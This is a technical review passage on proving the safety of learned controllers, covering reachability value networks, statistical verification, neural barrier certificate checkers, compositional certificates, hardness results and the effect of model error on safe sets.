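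The theorem did lead to a useful change in the training. Hofgard trained the finished network further on the worst residual in each sample instead of the average. After about five minutes, the errors for vehicles facing each other had shrunk noticeably.

### Working backwards in windows

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) avoids slopes by returning to the step-by-step recursion, which needs only the value at the next state. Reinforcement learning methods also use this recursion, but they usually train the controller, the disturbance and the value function together, so each learns from two others that keep changing. Feng and colleagues instead train them in a fixed order.

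They first divide the horizon into windows, each with its own value network and its own network for choosing actions. In their two-car problem, the 8-second horizon has 160 steps, which they group into 16 windows of ten. They train the last window first, because the correct value at its end is the margin. Once a window is trained, they freeze its networks and use its values as the end condition for the window before it.

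Within a window, the recursion requires the best control and the worst disturbance at each state. Feng and colleagues assume that the effect of each control on the motion is proportional to its size. In continuous time, the best choice is then always an extreme, such as full braking or none. They therefore take one control at a time, simulate a single step at each of its two extremes, and compare the values of the resulting states. For the car at 30 m and 20 m/s, full braking gives a value of 5 m and coasting gives −15 m, so full braking is better. For a disturbance, they keep the extreme with the lower value. A system with 79 controls needs 158 evaluations per state, whereas trying every combination of extremes would take 2⁷⁹, or about 6 × 10²³.

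The action network learns to imitate the winning extremes, with less weight on states where the two were nearly equal. The value network is then trained on targets that come half from a single step with the winning extremes and half from simulations of up to five steps in which the action network chooses the actions.

Before freezing a window, Feng and colleagues use longer simulations to correct its learned values. They start from many states inside the window, run the learned actions to its end, and record either the smallest margin along the way or the frozen value at the end, whichever is lower. They then train the value network to match these results, with extra weight on states it had classed as safe but that failed in simulation.

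The windows contribute most to the method's success rate. In the two-car problem, the full method succeeded in 99.71 per cent of runs from ordinary starting positions. The rate fell to 9.32 per cent with one network for the whole horizon, 65.57 per cent without the correction, and 85.53 per cent without the extra weight on unsafe errors.

Using only extreme controls can introduce errors. Feng and colleagues give the example of a narrow mountain ridge, where any extreme control sends the system over the edge and only an intermediate one keeps it on the ridge. If there is no disturbance, leaving out the intermediate controls can only lower the computed value, so any error is on the cautious side. When a disturbance is present, leaving out its intermediate values can raise the computed value, so the error can go either way.

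### What "verified" means

Feng and colleagues call a set verified if, with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, at most 1 per cent of its states lead to failure. This is a statistical guarantee, not a sound proof. Following the usual procedure, they simulate the learned controller from random states in the set and count failures. The method comes from Lin and Bansal's *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023).

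The required number of simulations, N, is easy to derive when there are no failures. Suppose that more than a fraction ε of the set is in fact unsafe. Each draw then succeeds with probability below 1 − ε, and all N succeed with probability below (1 − ε)^N. To keep the chance of being misled below β, it is enough that (1 − ε)^N ≤ β, which gives

N ≥ ln(1/β) / (−ln(1 − ε)) ≈ ln(1/β) / ε.

For β = 10⁻¹⁰ the logarithm is about 23, so ε = 1 per cent needs about 2,300 samples.

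The state dimension does not appear in the formula because each simulation yields one success or one failure, whether the state has two variables or 80. N depends mainly on how small a failure rate ε the analyst wants to establish. For ε = 10⁻⁹ and β = 10⁻¹⁰, N is about 2.3 × 10¹⁰, and a computer running a thousand simulations per second would need almost nine months. Raising the confidence has a much smaller effect, since reducing β from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ only doubles N.

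If k of the N simulations fail, the condition becomes

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. Lin and Bansal derived the same bound from conformal prediction, a popular way of attaching error margins to the outputs of machine learning models, and proved that the two approaches are equivalent here.

A learned safe set often fails this test at first, so the analyst shrinks it by keeping only states whose learned value exceeds a threshold. Lin and Bansal's 2022 method raised the threshold until a fresh sample contained no failures. For three vehicles with nine state variables, this removed 26 per cent of the learned set. A single badly misjudged state can raise the threshold for every state, so the 2023 version tolerates some failures. On a similar nine-variable problem, lowering the certified safety level from 99.999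 to 99.974 per cent raised the verified share of the state space from 56 to 81 per cent.

Some networks are too inaccurate for any threshold to yield a safe set. For a rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, Lin and Bansal found no set that was 99.99 per cent safe. After they retrained the network on simulated outcomes, they could verify 19 per cent of the state space.

### Results by benchmark

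In the narrow passage problem, two cars travelling in opposite directions must get past a stranded vehicle. Each car has five state variables, two for position and one each for heading, speed and steering angle. A state counts as safe only if both cars can reach their goals within eight seconds without hitting anything or leaving the road. The quadrotor problem has 13 state variables, for position, orientation, velocity and rotation. For one second, the quadrotor must avoid a wall with an opening one metre square and stay within speed limits.

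Feng and colleagues compared their solver with DeepReachMPC, a later method related to DeepReach, and with reinforcement learning methods. In the table's "ordinary starts", the cars begin at opposite ends of the road, facing their goals at low speed. All figures are percentages.

| Problem | Method | Learned as safe | Verified | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, ordinary starts | DeepReachMPC | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.50 |
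| | Reinforcement learning | 99.97 | 0.00 | 3.52 |
| | Feng and colleagues | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.71 |
| Passage, whole state space | DeepReachMPC | 0.67 | 0.00 | – |
| | Reinforcement learning | 13.19 | 0.00 | – |
| | Feng and colleagues | 4.99 | 3.76 | 5.32 |
| Quadrotor, whole state space | DeepReachMPC | 2.06 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 67.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Feng and colleagues | 3.73 | 3.65 | 4.82 |

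The new solver failed in 286 of 100,000 runs from the ordinary starts. By the binomial formula, the failure rate is at most about 0.4 per cent at the stated confidence, below the 1 per cent limit. The reinforcement learning rows show why the test is necessary. For the quadrotor, reinforcement learning classed two thirds of the state space as safe, but its controller failed from every state sampled.

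Verified volumes depend on the range of states over which they are measured, so a figure below 4 per cent is not necessarily a poor result. For the car and the wall, if distances run up to 10 m and speeds up to 100 m/s, the exact safe set covers 8.4 per cent of the range. In the passage problem, many random states have a car facing away from its goal or heading for an obstacle too fast to stop. From most random quadrotor states, gravity will push vertical speed past its limit whatever the controller does. The safe fraction also shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. If a state is safe only when each of ten variables lies in a particular three quarters of its range, 5.6 per cent of states are safe.

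Nobody knows the true volume of the safe set in either problem, or how much of it the solver missed. The successful runs give a lower limit, since a state from which the controller succeeds must be safe. The verified sets are about 70 and 75 per cent as large as the sets of states from which the same controllers succeeded, and a better controller might succeed from more states. Feng and colleagues tried two conventional controllers on the quadrotor, and these succeeded from only 0.3 and 2.1 per cent of states. The one-second horizon also makes the quadrotor results look better than a longer one would, because a quadrotor that starts 4 m from the wall at 2 m/s has covered only half the distance when the simulation ends.

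The benchmark with 40 and 80 variables has a known exact solution. It consists of one "publisher" variable, which has no control, and 39 or 79 "subscribers" with one control each. The task is to reach a target region. The function that defines the target is a sum of terms, each involving the publisher and one subscriber, and the dynamics also decompose, so researchers can build the exact solution from small problems. The same kind of shortcut works for two cars driving towards separate walls.

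With 80 variables, the new solver's mean squared error was 0.023, against 0.026 for DeepReachMPC and 5.886 for reinforcement learning. The solver wrongly accepted 2.1 per cent of the states that cannot reach the target, about the same as DeepReachMPC. Feng and colleagues gave the solver no information about the decomposition, so the result shows that it can be trained with 80 inputs and 79 controls. It may be less accurate on an 80-variable problem whose parts interact strongly, and the paper reports no verified volume for this benchmark.

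The network with the most inputs in the paper is for a small racing car. Of its 16,390 inputs, 16,384 are the pixels of a 128 × 128 overhead picture of the track around the car. The other six are steering angle, speed, rate of turn, sideways slip, the assumed strength of the disturbance, and time. The simulated system has only eight state variables: two for position, the heading, the steering angle, the speed, the rate of turn, the sideways slip, and the disturbance strength. For a given track, the car's position, heading and speed determine every pixel, so the pixels cannot vary independently as state variables can.

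Feng and colleagues used the learned value function as a safety filter for a badly tuned controller. In 50 simulated 40-second trials, the filtered car had no collisions on either the training tracks or new ones. Without the filter, it crashed in about half the trials. They then adapted the network to a physical model car, which completed ten laps of a new track at up to 1.5 m/s without a collision. The unfiltered car hit the barriers three times in its first lap. The computer drew the overhead picture from a map made on a slow warm-up lap, and a motion-capture system supplied the car's position. These are empirical tests, and 50 trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of nearly 6 per cent.

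### What the samples hide

A failure rate of 1 per cent over a set is an average, and the rate can be much higher in some parts of the set. In ten dimensions, a region that spans half the range of every variable holds only 1/1,024 of the volume. Every state in such a region could be unsafe and add less than 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate, even though the system might spend most of its time there.

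The states that matter most may also be scarce in the sample. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, point out that trajectories which only just avoid a violation are rare under uniform sampling. They compute such trajectories by starting where a path would just touch the edge of the permitted region and solving the optimal control equations backwards in time. Adding states from these trajectories to DeepReach's training data reduced failures for a racing vehicle with eight state variables. A statistical guarantee for the improved network still applies only to the distribution from which the test states came.

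If each encounter starts from an independent random state and fails 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one failure in 100 encounters is 63 per cent. An opponent who can choose the starting state can cause a failure if the set contains any unsafe state within reach, and a bound on the average failure rate cannot rule out such a state.

The passage, quadrotor, 40-variable and 80-variable benchmarks have no disturbances, so one successful simulation shows that its starting state is safe for the length of the horizon, apart from what might happen between time steps. If there is a disturbance, a successful simulation shows only that the system stayed safe under the particular disturbance simulated. Lin and Bansal left worst-case disturbances to future work in both papers.

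A separate experiment by Feng and colleagues shows how much a controller's measured performance depends on its opponent. In a ten-variable chase, two learned pursuers act as the controller and an evader acts as the disturbance. The pursuers caught an evader that used a conventional control method in 88 per cent of trials, but caught a learned evader in only 42 per cent. Testing only against the conventional evader would have badly overestimated the pursuers. Even the 42 per cent figure may be too high, since a better evader may exist.

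Errors can also build up during training. If the value at the next step is too high, the target for the present step can be too high by the same amount, and each window adds its own error. If each of sixteen windows overestimates the value by 0.1 m, the total error could reach 1.6 m. The controller makes this worse because it chooses the action with the highest learned value, and so tends to pick states whose values are overestimated. A learned disturbance that misses the worst case also makes the values too high. The correction step limits this build-up but does not eliminate it. When Feng and colleagues halved the time step in the passage problem from 0.05 to 0.025 seconds, doubling the number of steps, the success rate fell from 99.71 to 82.01 per cent. They attribute such losses partly to errors passing from window to window.

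### Sound proofs in two to six dimensions

A sound proof would close these gaps for the model, because it covers every state in the set. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced such proofs for nine control tasks with two to six state variables in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. For a fixed controller, they prove that no state in the learned set violates the safety constraint and that each step from a state in the set leads to a state in the set. A system that starts in the set therefore stays safe indefinitely, not just for a chosen horizon.

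To prove the statements, Yang and colleagues turn the networks into a system of linear constraints with a yes-or-no variable for each unit, and a solver searches for a counterexample. Whenever it finds one, they train the network on it and try again. The final proof took half a second for the easiest task, which has two state variables, and about five minutes for a robot dog with five. A robot arm with six state variables took only 5.5 seconds because its dynamics are linear, but it needed 15 attempts. They also trained the networks to have fewer linear pieces, which shortens the search. Without this, three of the nine tasks exceeded a two-hour limit, including two with only four state variables.

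The verified sets also leave out some safe states. For the robot arm and for a pole balanced on a cart, they contain only about 40 per cent of the states from which the controller is actually safe. But without verification, a computed safe set can include unsafe states. Other researchers had trained a value network for the same robot dog without verifying it, and Yang and colleagues found a state that the network classed as safe but from which the robot violated the obstacle constraint.

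The value networks in these proofs have 64 hidden units each. Those of Feng and colleagues have more than 8,000, and the passage problem uses 16 of these networks. Each extra unit can double the number of on-off combinations, so the same search is infeasible at that size unless most combinations can be ruled out early.

Even at the smaller size, the proofs do not always cover the original equations of motion. The solver accepts only piecewise linear functions, so for tasks with nonlinear dynamics Yang and colleagues trained another network to imitate the motion and proved safety for that network. For the pole on the cart, the proof does not bound the difference between that network and the original equations.

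## Checking neural barrier certificates

Yang and colleagues stopped at six state variables and 64 hidden units because the final proof, rather than the training, required too much computation. Neural barrier certificates have the same problem. A network can quickly learn a plausible barrier function, but someone then has to prove that it is a barrier.

A barrier certificate h replaces a claim about every trajectory with three claims about single states: h is at least zero at every starting state, h is negative at every failure state, and h does not decrease along the system's motion wherever h = 0. Each claim still covers a continuum of states. A billion test points spread evenly over ten dimensions amount to about eight per axis, and a claim that holds at all of them can fail in between. If the analyst knows how fast the expressions in these claims can change from one state to the next,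 tests at sufficiently close points are enough for a proof. But those points form a grid whose size grows exponentially with the dimension. The methods below try to verify the claims over whole regions at once.

### Polynomials and sums of squares

When h and the dynamics are polynomials, each claim says that some polynomial is never negative on some region. Sum-of-squares programming proves this by rewriting the polynomial as a sum of squares. For example,

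2x² + 2xy + y² = x² + (x + y)²,

and the right-hand side cannot be negative. To find such a rewriting, a computer lists the monomials up to half the degree, here x and y, and looks for a matrix Q for which the polynomial equals zᵀQz, where z is the list. If Q has no negative eigenvalues, the polynomial is a sum of squares. In the example, Q has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1).

The search for Q is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers handle well. If the system has no control left to choose, the solver can find the coefficients of h at the same time. To prove a claim on only part of the state space, the analyst adds terms that describe the region, and each term adds another matrix.

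For a polynomial of degree 2k in n variables, the central matrix has C(n + k, k) rows, one for each monomial of degree k or less.

| State variables | Rows at degree 6 | Rows at degree 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 45 |
| 6 | 84 | 3,003 |
| 10 | 286 | 43,758 |
| 50 | 23,426 | 1.9 billion |

At a fixed degree, this growth is far slower than a grid's but still steep enough to stop the calculation. At degree 6, the number of rows grows roughly as n³/6. A standard solver also stores a table with one row and one column for each coefficient of the polynomial. At degree 6, that table takes about half a gigabyte in 10 dimensions and more than eight million gigabytes in 50.

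A low-degree polynomial may prove only a weak bound. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, by Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), includes a two-variable system with random disturbances that has to reach a target before it leaves a disc. The proven lower bound on its probability of success was 15 per cent with a polynomial of degree 8, 50 per cent with degree 10 and 65 per cent with degree 16, while the solving time rose from about 2.5 to 18 seconds. Degree 16 would be computationally infeasible for a system with ten variables.

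The method also fails to prove some true claims. For example, the polynomial x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1 is never negative, but it is not a sum of squares. The method also does not directly apply to the many systems whose dynamics include sines or exponentials.

Neural networks avoid these restrictions because they can represent complicated boundaries and do not need polynomial dynamics, but they are not always better in practice. Cao and colleagues also trained small networks, with two hidden layers of four or eight units, and allowed ten rounds of finding and repairing violations. This produced no valid certificate on two of their three examples, including the one above, although polynomials had succeeded.

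### Following the boundary piece by piece

Two methods for checking neural barriers appeared in November 2025. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) covers networks of ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero. Such a network is linear wherever the same units are active, so the boundary h = 0 consists of flat pieces.

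A small example is h = 1 − |x| − |y|, which a network with four ReLU units can compute exactly. Its boundary is a diamond. Suppose x changes at the rate −x and y at the rate −y, so both move towards zero. On the side where both are positive, h has slopes (−1, −1), so it increases at the rate x + y, which equals 1 there, and the flow points inwards. The same is true of the other three sides, so the diamond is a safe set.

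At the corners h has no gradient, so the ordinary barrier condition does not apply. Some earlier checkers assigned a slope there anyway, which Ren and colleagues show is not mathematically justified. An earlier exact method checked every combination of regions that meet on the boundary, and ten regions meeting at one point have 1,023 combinations. Under the new theorem, it is enough to check each flat piece separately, because no trajectory leaves the set if and only if the flow never points outwards on any piece, including its edges. Since this condition is necessary as well as sufficient, a violation proves that the certificate is false.

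The checker works as follows:

1. It picks one state with h > 0 and one with h < 0, and repeatedly halves the line between them until it has located a piece of the boundary.
2. It finds which sides of the surrounding region the boundary crosses, moves to the neighbouring regions, and repeats this until no new pieces turn up.
3. On each piece, it searches for a state where the flow points outwards. If the dynamics are nonlinear and the search finds nothing, a solver tries to prove that no such state exists.
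4. It checks the starting and failure sets against the same pieces.

Ren and colleagues tested 24 trained certificates on four systems that had no control input left to choose. The table lists some of the certificates, where "8 + 8" means two layers of eight hidden units each.

| State variables | Hidden units | Boundary pieces | Time (s) | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 48 | 3.89 | valid |
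| 2 | 96 + 96 | 348 | 774 | false |
| 3 | 32 | 168 | 5.29 | valid |
| 3 | 96 + 96 | 15,558 | 19,686 | valid |
| 4 | 32 | 1,204 | 88 | valid |
| 4 | 48 | 8,762 | 9,993 | valid |
| 6 | 8 + 8 | 687 | 348 | valid |
| 6 | 10 + 10 | 3,052 | 1,953 | false |
| 6 | 12 + 12 | 7,728 | 31,113 | false |

Seven of the 24 certificates were false, including the one that took the longest to check, at more than eight and a half hours. Listing the pieces took almost all of that time, and the search that found the error took 13 seconds. Testing each piece as soon as it was listed might have caught the error much earlier, but confirming a valid certificate would still require listing every piece.

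A system can be safe even if its learned certificate is false. In the six-variable benchmark, every variable decays towards zero. The starting states lie within 0.2 of the origin and the failure states are more than six units away, so the function h = 1 − (x₁² + … + x₆²) gives a one-line proof of safety. As the system evolves, h increases everywhere except at the origin, where it stays constant. The computation took hours because of the form of the learned certificate, since the system itself is about as easy as a six-variable system can be.

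The diamond's equivalent in n dimensions needs only 2n units, but its boundary has 2ⁿ flat pieces, or 1,024 in ten dimensions and about 10¹⁵ in 50. Symmetry makes these pieces easy to check together. A trained network generally has no such symmetry, so the checker has to examine every piece.

### Bounding whole regions at once

Vertovec and colleagues' checker covers the state space with simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) and tries to settle each one with bounds that are linear in the state. A linear function on a simplex takes its smallest value at a corner, so the bounds only need to be checked at the corners. The checker does not list the network's flat pieces, and it also accepts smooth units such as tanh, an S-shaped curve with no flat pieces.

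The rate at which h changes is the difficult part to check because it is the product of the gradient of h and the dynamics, and the gradient is itself a product with one factor for each layer of the network. The checker encloses each factor between linear bounds and then bounds the products. For instance, if a and b both lie between 0 and 1, then ab ≥ a + b − 1, because (1 − a)(1 − b) cannot be negative. At a = b = ½, the true product is ¼ but the bound is 0, an error of ¼. If the ranges of a and b are half as wide, the error at the midpoint falls to 1/16.

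The bounds on each simplex may prove that the barrier condition holds throughout it, prove that some state in it violates the condition, or be too loose to show either. In the last case, the checker cuts the simplex in half at the midpoint of its longest edge and checks both halves. Most cuts happen where h or its rate of change is close to the limit.

The condition includes the best available control and covers the whole interior of the safe set, so the result is suitable for a safety filter. Vertovec and colleagues proved all six of their test certificates valid. The table compares their checker with dReal, a general-purpose solver for nonlinear formulas, which they ran on the four benchmarks that have no control.

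| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden units | Regions | Time (s) | dReal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 | 2 | 64 + 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 | 635 |
| Barrier 3 | 2 | 64 + 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 | 1,820 |
| 2D Control | 2 | 64 + 64 + 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 | – |
| Darboux | 2 | 128 + 256 + 128 | 9,142 | 145 | timed out |
| Barrier 4 | 3 | 64 + 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 | timed out |
| Cart-Pole | 4 | 64 + 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 | – |

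Barrier 4 is a simple model of a drone avoiding an obstacle. In Cart-Pole, a cart with a pole hinged to it must stay within 2 m of the centre of its track. The model covers pole angles up to 30 degrees, and a falling pole does not count as failure. The formula in the paper places no condition on the edges of that range. Unless h is negative there, the pole can tip past 30 degrees into states the proof does not cover.

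In these results, a larger network increases the time needed to check each region, and more state variables increase the number of regions needed. The Darboux network has about 15 times as many parameters as the Barrier 2 network, and each of its regions took about 14 times as long. Barrier 2 and Cart-Pole use hidden layers of the same size and took a similar time per region, but Cart-Pole needed about 2,100 times as many regions. The benchmarks also differ in their dynamics, so these ratios are only a rough guide to how the time per region and the number of regions grow.

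The number of regions grows with the number of variables because halving a region's width in every direction produces about four smaller regions in two dimensions and 16 in four, while improving the bounds only about fourfold in either case. If each variable beyond the fourth multiplied the number of regions by only ten, a quadrotor with 13 state variables would need 3 × 10¹⁵ regions, and the check would take nearly 70,000 years at the speed of the Cart-Pole run. That run used a modest graphics card, but a card a thousand times faster would still need decades.

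For the piece-by-piece checker, both obstacles affect the number of pieces. With 32 hidden units in one layer, Ren and colleagues found 48 pieces in two dimensions, 168 in three and 1,204 in four. In four dimensions, increasing the layer from 16 to 48 units raised the number from 308 to 8,762. Such a layer with 32 units can divide a plane into at most 529 linear regions, but six-dimensional space into more than a million.

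Later work in 2026 mainly reduces the computation per region or the number of splits. *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses the known shape of curves such as tanh to compute tighter bounds on the gradient, so the checker can decide larger regions without splitting them. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to give barrier conditions to an existing network verifier, which bounds and splits regions in parallel on graphics processors. Both techniques still have to cover the state space. Like the aircraft network verifiers, these tools must also control their own rounding errors for their results to be strictly sound.

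### Certificates for many similar agents

A system with hundreds of state variables often consists of many small parts, such as the vehicles in a convoy or the generators in a power grid. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) calls building a single certificate for such a network intractable. The alternative, called a compositional certificate, is to certify each part separately and then prove that the certificates fit together.

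Suppose each agent has one variable, which should stay between −1 and 1. Agent i's variable changes at the rate −xᵢ + g·xⱼ, where xⱼ is a neighbour's variable and g is a positive number that measures the neighbour's influence. If the neighbour is within range, then at xᵢ = 1 the rate is at most −1 + g. When g is 1 or less, xᵢ cannot rise above 1, and the same argument works at −1. So the whole group stays within range, however many agents it has. Assuming that the neighbour is within range does not make the argument circular, because the states in which every agent is within range form a box, and the calculation covers each face of that box.

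This is a simple case of small-gain reasoning, which requires the parts to influence each other only weakly. It can reject systems that are safe. Take two agents with strong influences of opposite sign:

- x₁ changes at the rate −x₁ + 1.2x₂
- x₂ changes at the rate −x₂ − 1.2x₁

At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the first variable is rising, so the box is not a safe set. But x₁² + x₂² always falls because the two influences cancel in the sum, so any circle around the origin is safe. Dissipativity reasoning can find this certificate by tracking how much each part can raise its neighbours' certificates and requiring the total to balance. According to the survey, most compositional methods use one of these two arguments.

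*Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) relies on a different property of the parts, monotonicity. A part is monotone if raising its starting values, or the inputs from its neighbours, never lowers any of its later values. Road traffic can behave like this, since extra cars on a road now do not normally lead to fewer cars later. A pendulum is not monotone, because starting it further to the right makes it later swing further to the left. For a monotone part, the trajectories from the lowest and highest corners of a box of starting values enclose all the others, so checking those two is enough to cover the whole box. The method learns a neural barrier for each part from samples. Every part must be monotone, though the network as a whole need not be.

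In these examples the list of neighbours is fixed. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) covers agents whose neighbours change over time, as in a group of moving robots. Its certificates must also show that the agents reach their goals, which may require them to cooperate.

All of these methods save work only if each agent depends on a few neighbours and the failure set consists of conditions on single agents or small groups. Collisions between pairs of vehicles fit this pattern, but a limit on the total load of a power grid involves every part of the grid. When the agents are identical, one local check can cover all of them, but it must handle an agent's own variables together with those of its neighbours. For a group of 13-variable quadrotors, that check would already be beyond the two checkers described above.

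### How hard the problem is in theory

Better algorithms might still make these checks cheap. Complexity theory gives reasons to doubt it, at least for the worst networks.

Checking that h is negative at every failure state is a standard network verification problem that doesn't involve the dynamics. It is already NP-hard for ReLU networks, so an algorithm that solved every case in time polynomial in the size of the network would prove that P = NP. The proof turns logical formulas into networks. For two inputs that are each 0 or 1, a unit that computes max(0, a + b − 1) outputs 1 only if both are 1, so it acts as a logical "and". Other units supply "or" and "not" and rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Finding an input that makes the network's output positive is then the same as finding values that make the formula true.

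In this construction the network has one input for each variable in the formula, so hard cases have many inputs, but a barrier certificate for a car has only a few. If both the number of inputs d and the number of layers are fixed, listing the linear regions takes polynomial time. A network with ℓ layers, counting the output layer, and at most n units in each hidden layer has at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. Because d is in the exponent, this bound is 10¹⁸ for a network with six inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 units. An algorithm that took 2^d · n³ steps would need only 6.4 × 10¹⁰. Theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm like this, in which the dimension contributes only a factor separate from n.

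Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that a fixed-parameter algorithm for verification, with the input dimension as the parameter, is unlikely to exist, even for networks with one hidden layer. Given a graph whose vertices have k colours, they construct a network whose output is positive for some input exactly when the graph contains k vertices, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. The network's input dimension grows only in proportion to k, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for verification would give one for the graph problem, which most complexity theorists consider impossible. Verification is therefore W[1]-hard in the input dimension, and for deeper networks it is hard for higher levels of the W hierarchy.

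Froese and colleagues also derived running-time bounds from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard problem about logical formulas, needs time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported in "The Exponential Time Refutation". The following results depended on it and have lost their support:

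- For a fixed number of layers, verification needs time of at least n^(c·d) for some constant c, so that listing the regions is essentially the best possible method.
- For a fixed number of inputs, the exponent must grow in proportion to the number of layers.
- Similar bounds apply to computing a network's Lipschitz constant, which measures how fast its output can change, and to deciding whether one zonotope, a type of polytope common in reachability analysis, lies inside another.

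These bounds may still be true, but proving them now requires a different argument. The faster 3-SAT algorithm given by the refutation does not automatically lead to a faster network verifier.

NP-hardness still holds because it never depended on the hypothesis. W[1]-hardness also holds as a theorem about how the problems relate, but its practical meaning depends on the assumption that W[1]-hard problems have no fixed-parameter algorithms. The hypothesis implied this assumption, so its refutation removes one reason to believe the assumption but does not show that the assumption is false. Chow and Tsitsiklis's lower bound for value functions is unaffected because it bounds the number of queries an algorithm must make and uses no unproven assumption.

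The new 3-SAT algorithm also makes little difference to computations of practical size. Aaronson (2026) gives its running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). For 300 variables, which is also the number of hidden units in each ACAS Xu network, this is about 10⁵⁵ steps, ignoring constant factors.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that adding a little random noise to a network's weights does not remove the hard cases. This matters because a worst-case result allows most networks to be easy, and the hard ones might depend on precisely chosen weights that training would never produce. Restricting the form of the network can help more. Froese and colleagues show that one version of the Lipschitz constant, which is NP-hard to compute for ReLU networks in general, takes only polynomial time for networks designed to be convex in their inputs. However, the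 restriction leaves fewer barriers to choose from. If h is convex, for example, the states with h < 0 form a convex set, so a single such function cannot exclude two separate obstacles without also excluding the gap between them.

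## Certificates for dynamics learned from data

Most of the proofs so far assumed the equations of motion were known, but many engineers don't have them. They fit a model to measurements and prove safety for the model, and the proof applies to the real system only if they can bound the model error.

When engineers know a system's true equations, a computer can bound the error of a learned model at every state. Otherwise, any bound on the error between measurements depends on an assumption about how the system behaves there, and nobody can prove that assumption from the measurements alone.

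### Checking a network against known equations

An engineer who has the equations may still prefer a network, because network verifiers handle piecewise linear functions better than sines and square roots. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) proves that a network stays within a tolerance ε of the equations throughout a chosen range of states. The real motion is then the network's prediction plus a disturbance of at most ε, so a safety proof for the network that allows for this disturbance also holds for the equations.

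Their checker works as follows:

1. It divides the range into boxes. In each box it replaces the equations with their tangent at the centre, plus an interval that bounds how far the equations can bend away from the tangent.
2. If that interval is wider than ε, it cuts the box in half.
3. Otherwise a network verifier searches the box for a state where the network might miss the equations by more than ε. If no such state exists, the box is certified.
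4. If the verifier finds a candidate, the checker evaluates the true equations there. A false alarm leads to another cut, and a real violation is a counterexample.

One test system is a water tank whose level x changes at the rate 1.5 − √x. Between x = 3 and x = 5, the tangent at 4 lies up to 0.018 below the true curve. This exceeds the tolerance of 0.007, so the checker splits the box. Between 3 and 4, with a new tangent at 3.5, the gap is at most 0.005.

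The checker certified networks with three layers of 64 units for all ten benchmark systems, each in under two minutes. dReal timed out after an hour on eight of them. The largest benchmark, a spacecraft with a low-thrust engine, has seven inputs (five state variables and two controls). The checker treats each output separately and prioritizes cuts along the variables that make that output nonlinear, so it needs many fewer boxes when much of a system is linear.

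A low average error did not guarantee a low error everywhere. One network predicted 50 future states of a two-variable system with a mean squared error of 0.002, or a typical error of about 0.045, well within the tolerance of 0.1. The checker certified 99.03 per cent of the starting states but found two states, near a corner of the range, from which some predictions were off by more than the tolerance.

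The amount of computation also depends on more than the dimension. In another test, Mathiesen and colleagues compared a small network with a much larger one that had learned the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables. The comparison took 3.5 million boxes and 89 hours. The result bounds the difference between the two networks, but the larger one may still differ from the Lorenz equations.

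### How model error shrinks the safe set

A barrier proof can allow for model error by adding a margin. Let N(x, u) be the learned rates of change, each within ε of the true rate. The worst case is that every error pushes h downwards, so the barrier condition that Vertovec and colleagues check becomes

max over u of ∇h · N(x, u) − ε(|∂h/∂x₁| + … + |∂h/∂xₙ|) ≥ −γh.

The term with ε is the robust margin. If h has a slope of 1 in every variable, the margin is nε, so the same error per variable requires a margin six times as large in 12 dimensions as in two.

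For the car and the wall, suppose an engineer estimates the maximum braking as 8 m/s² from test data and can bound the error by ε. The proof can then use only 8 − ε of braking. The equation for distance needs no fitting, because d falls at the rate v by definition. The last column of the table covers distances up to 100 m and speeds up to 30 m/s.

| Error bound ε (m/s²) | Braking the proof can use (m/s²) | Distance needed at 20 m/s | Share of states certified |
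|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 25 m | 81% |
| 2 | 6 | 33 m | 75% |
| 4 | 4 | 50 m | 63% |
| 6 | 2 | 100 m | 44% |
| 7 | 1 | 200 m | 31% |
| 8 | 0 | none is enough | 0% |

In the last row, only parked cars are still certified. Other systems lose their whole safe set at once as the error bound grows. For example, suppose a variable x must stay between −1 and 1 and changes at the rate u + w, where the control u ranges from −1 to 1 and the model error w from −ε to ε. If ε is at most 1, the control can cancel the error and the whole interval is safe. For any larger ε, the error can push x out of the interval from every starting point, so the safe set is empty. The real system may still be safe, since the actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

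### How many measurements a Lipschitz bound needs

The most common way to bound the error between measurements is to assume a Lipschitz constant L. The error then changes between any two states by at most L times the distance between them.

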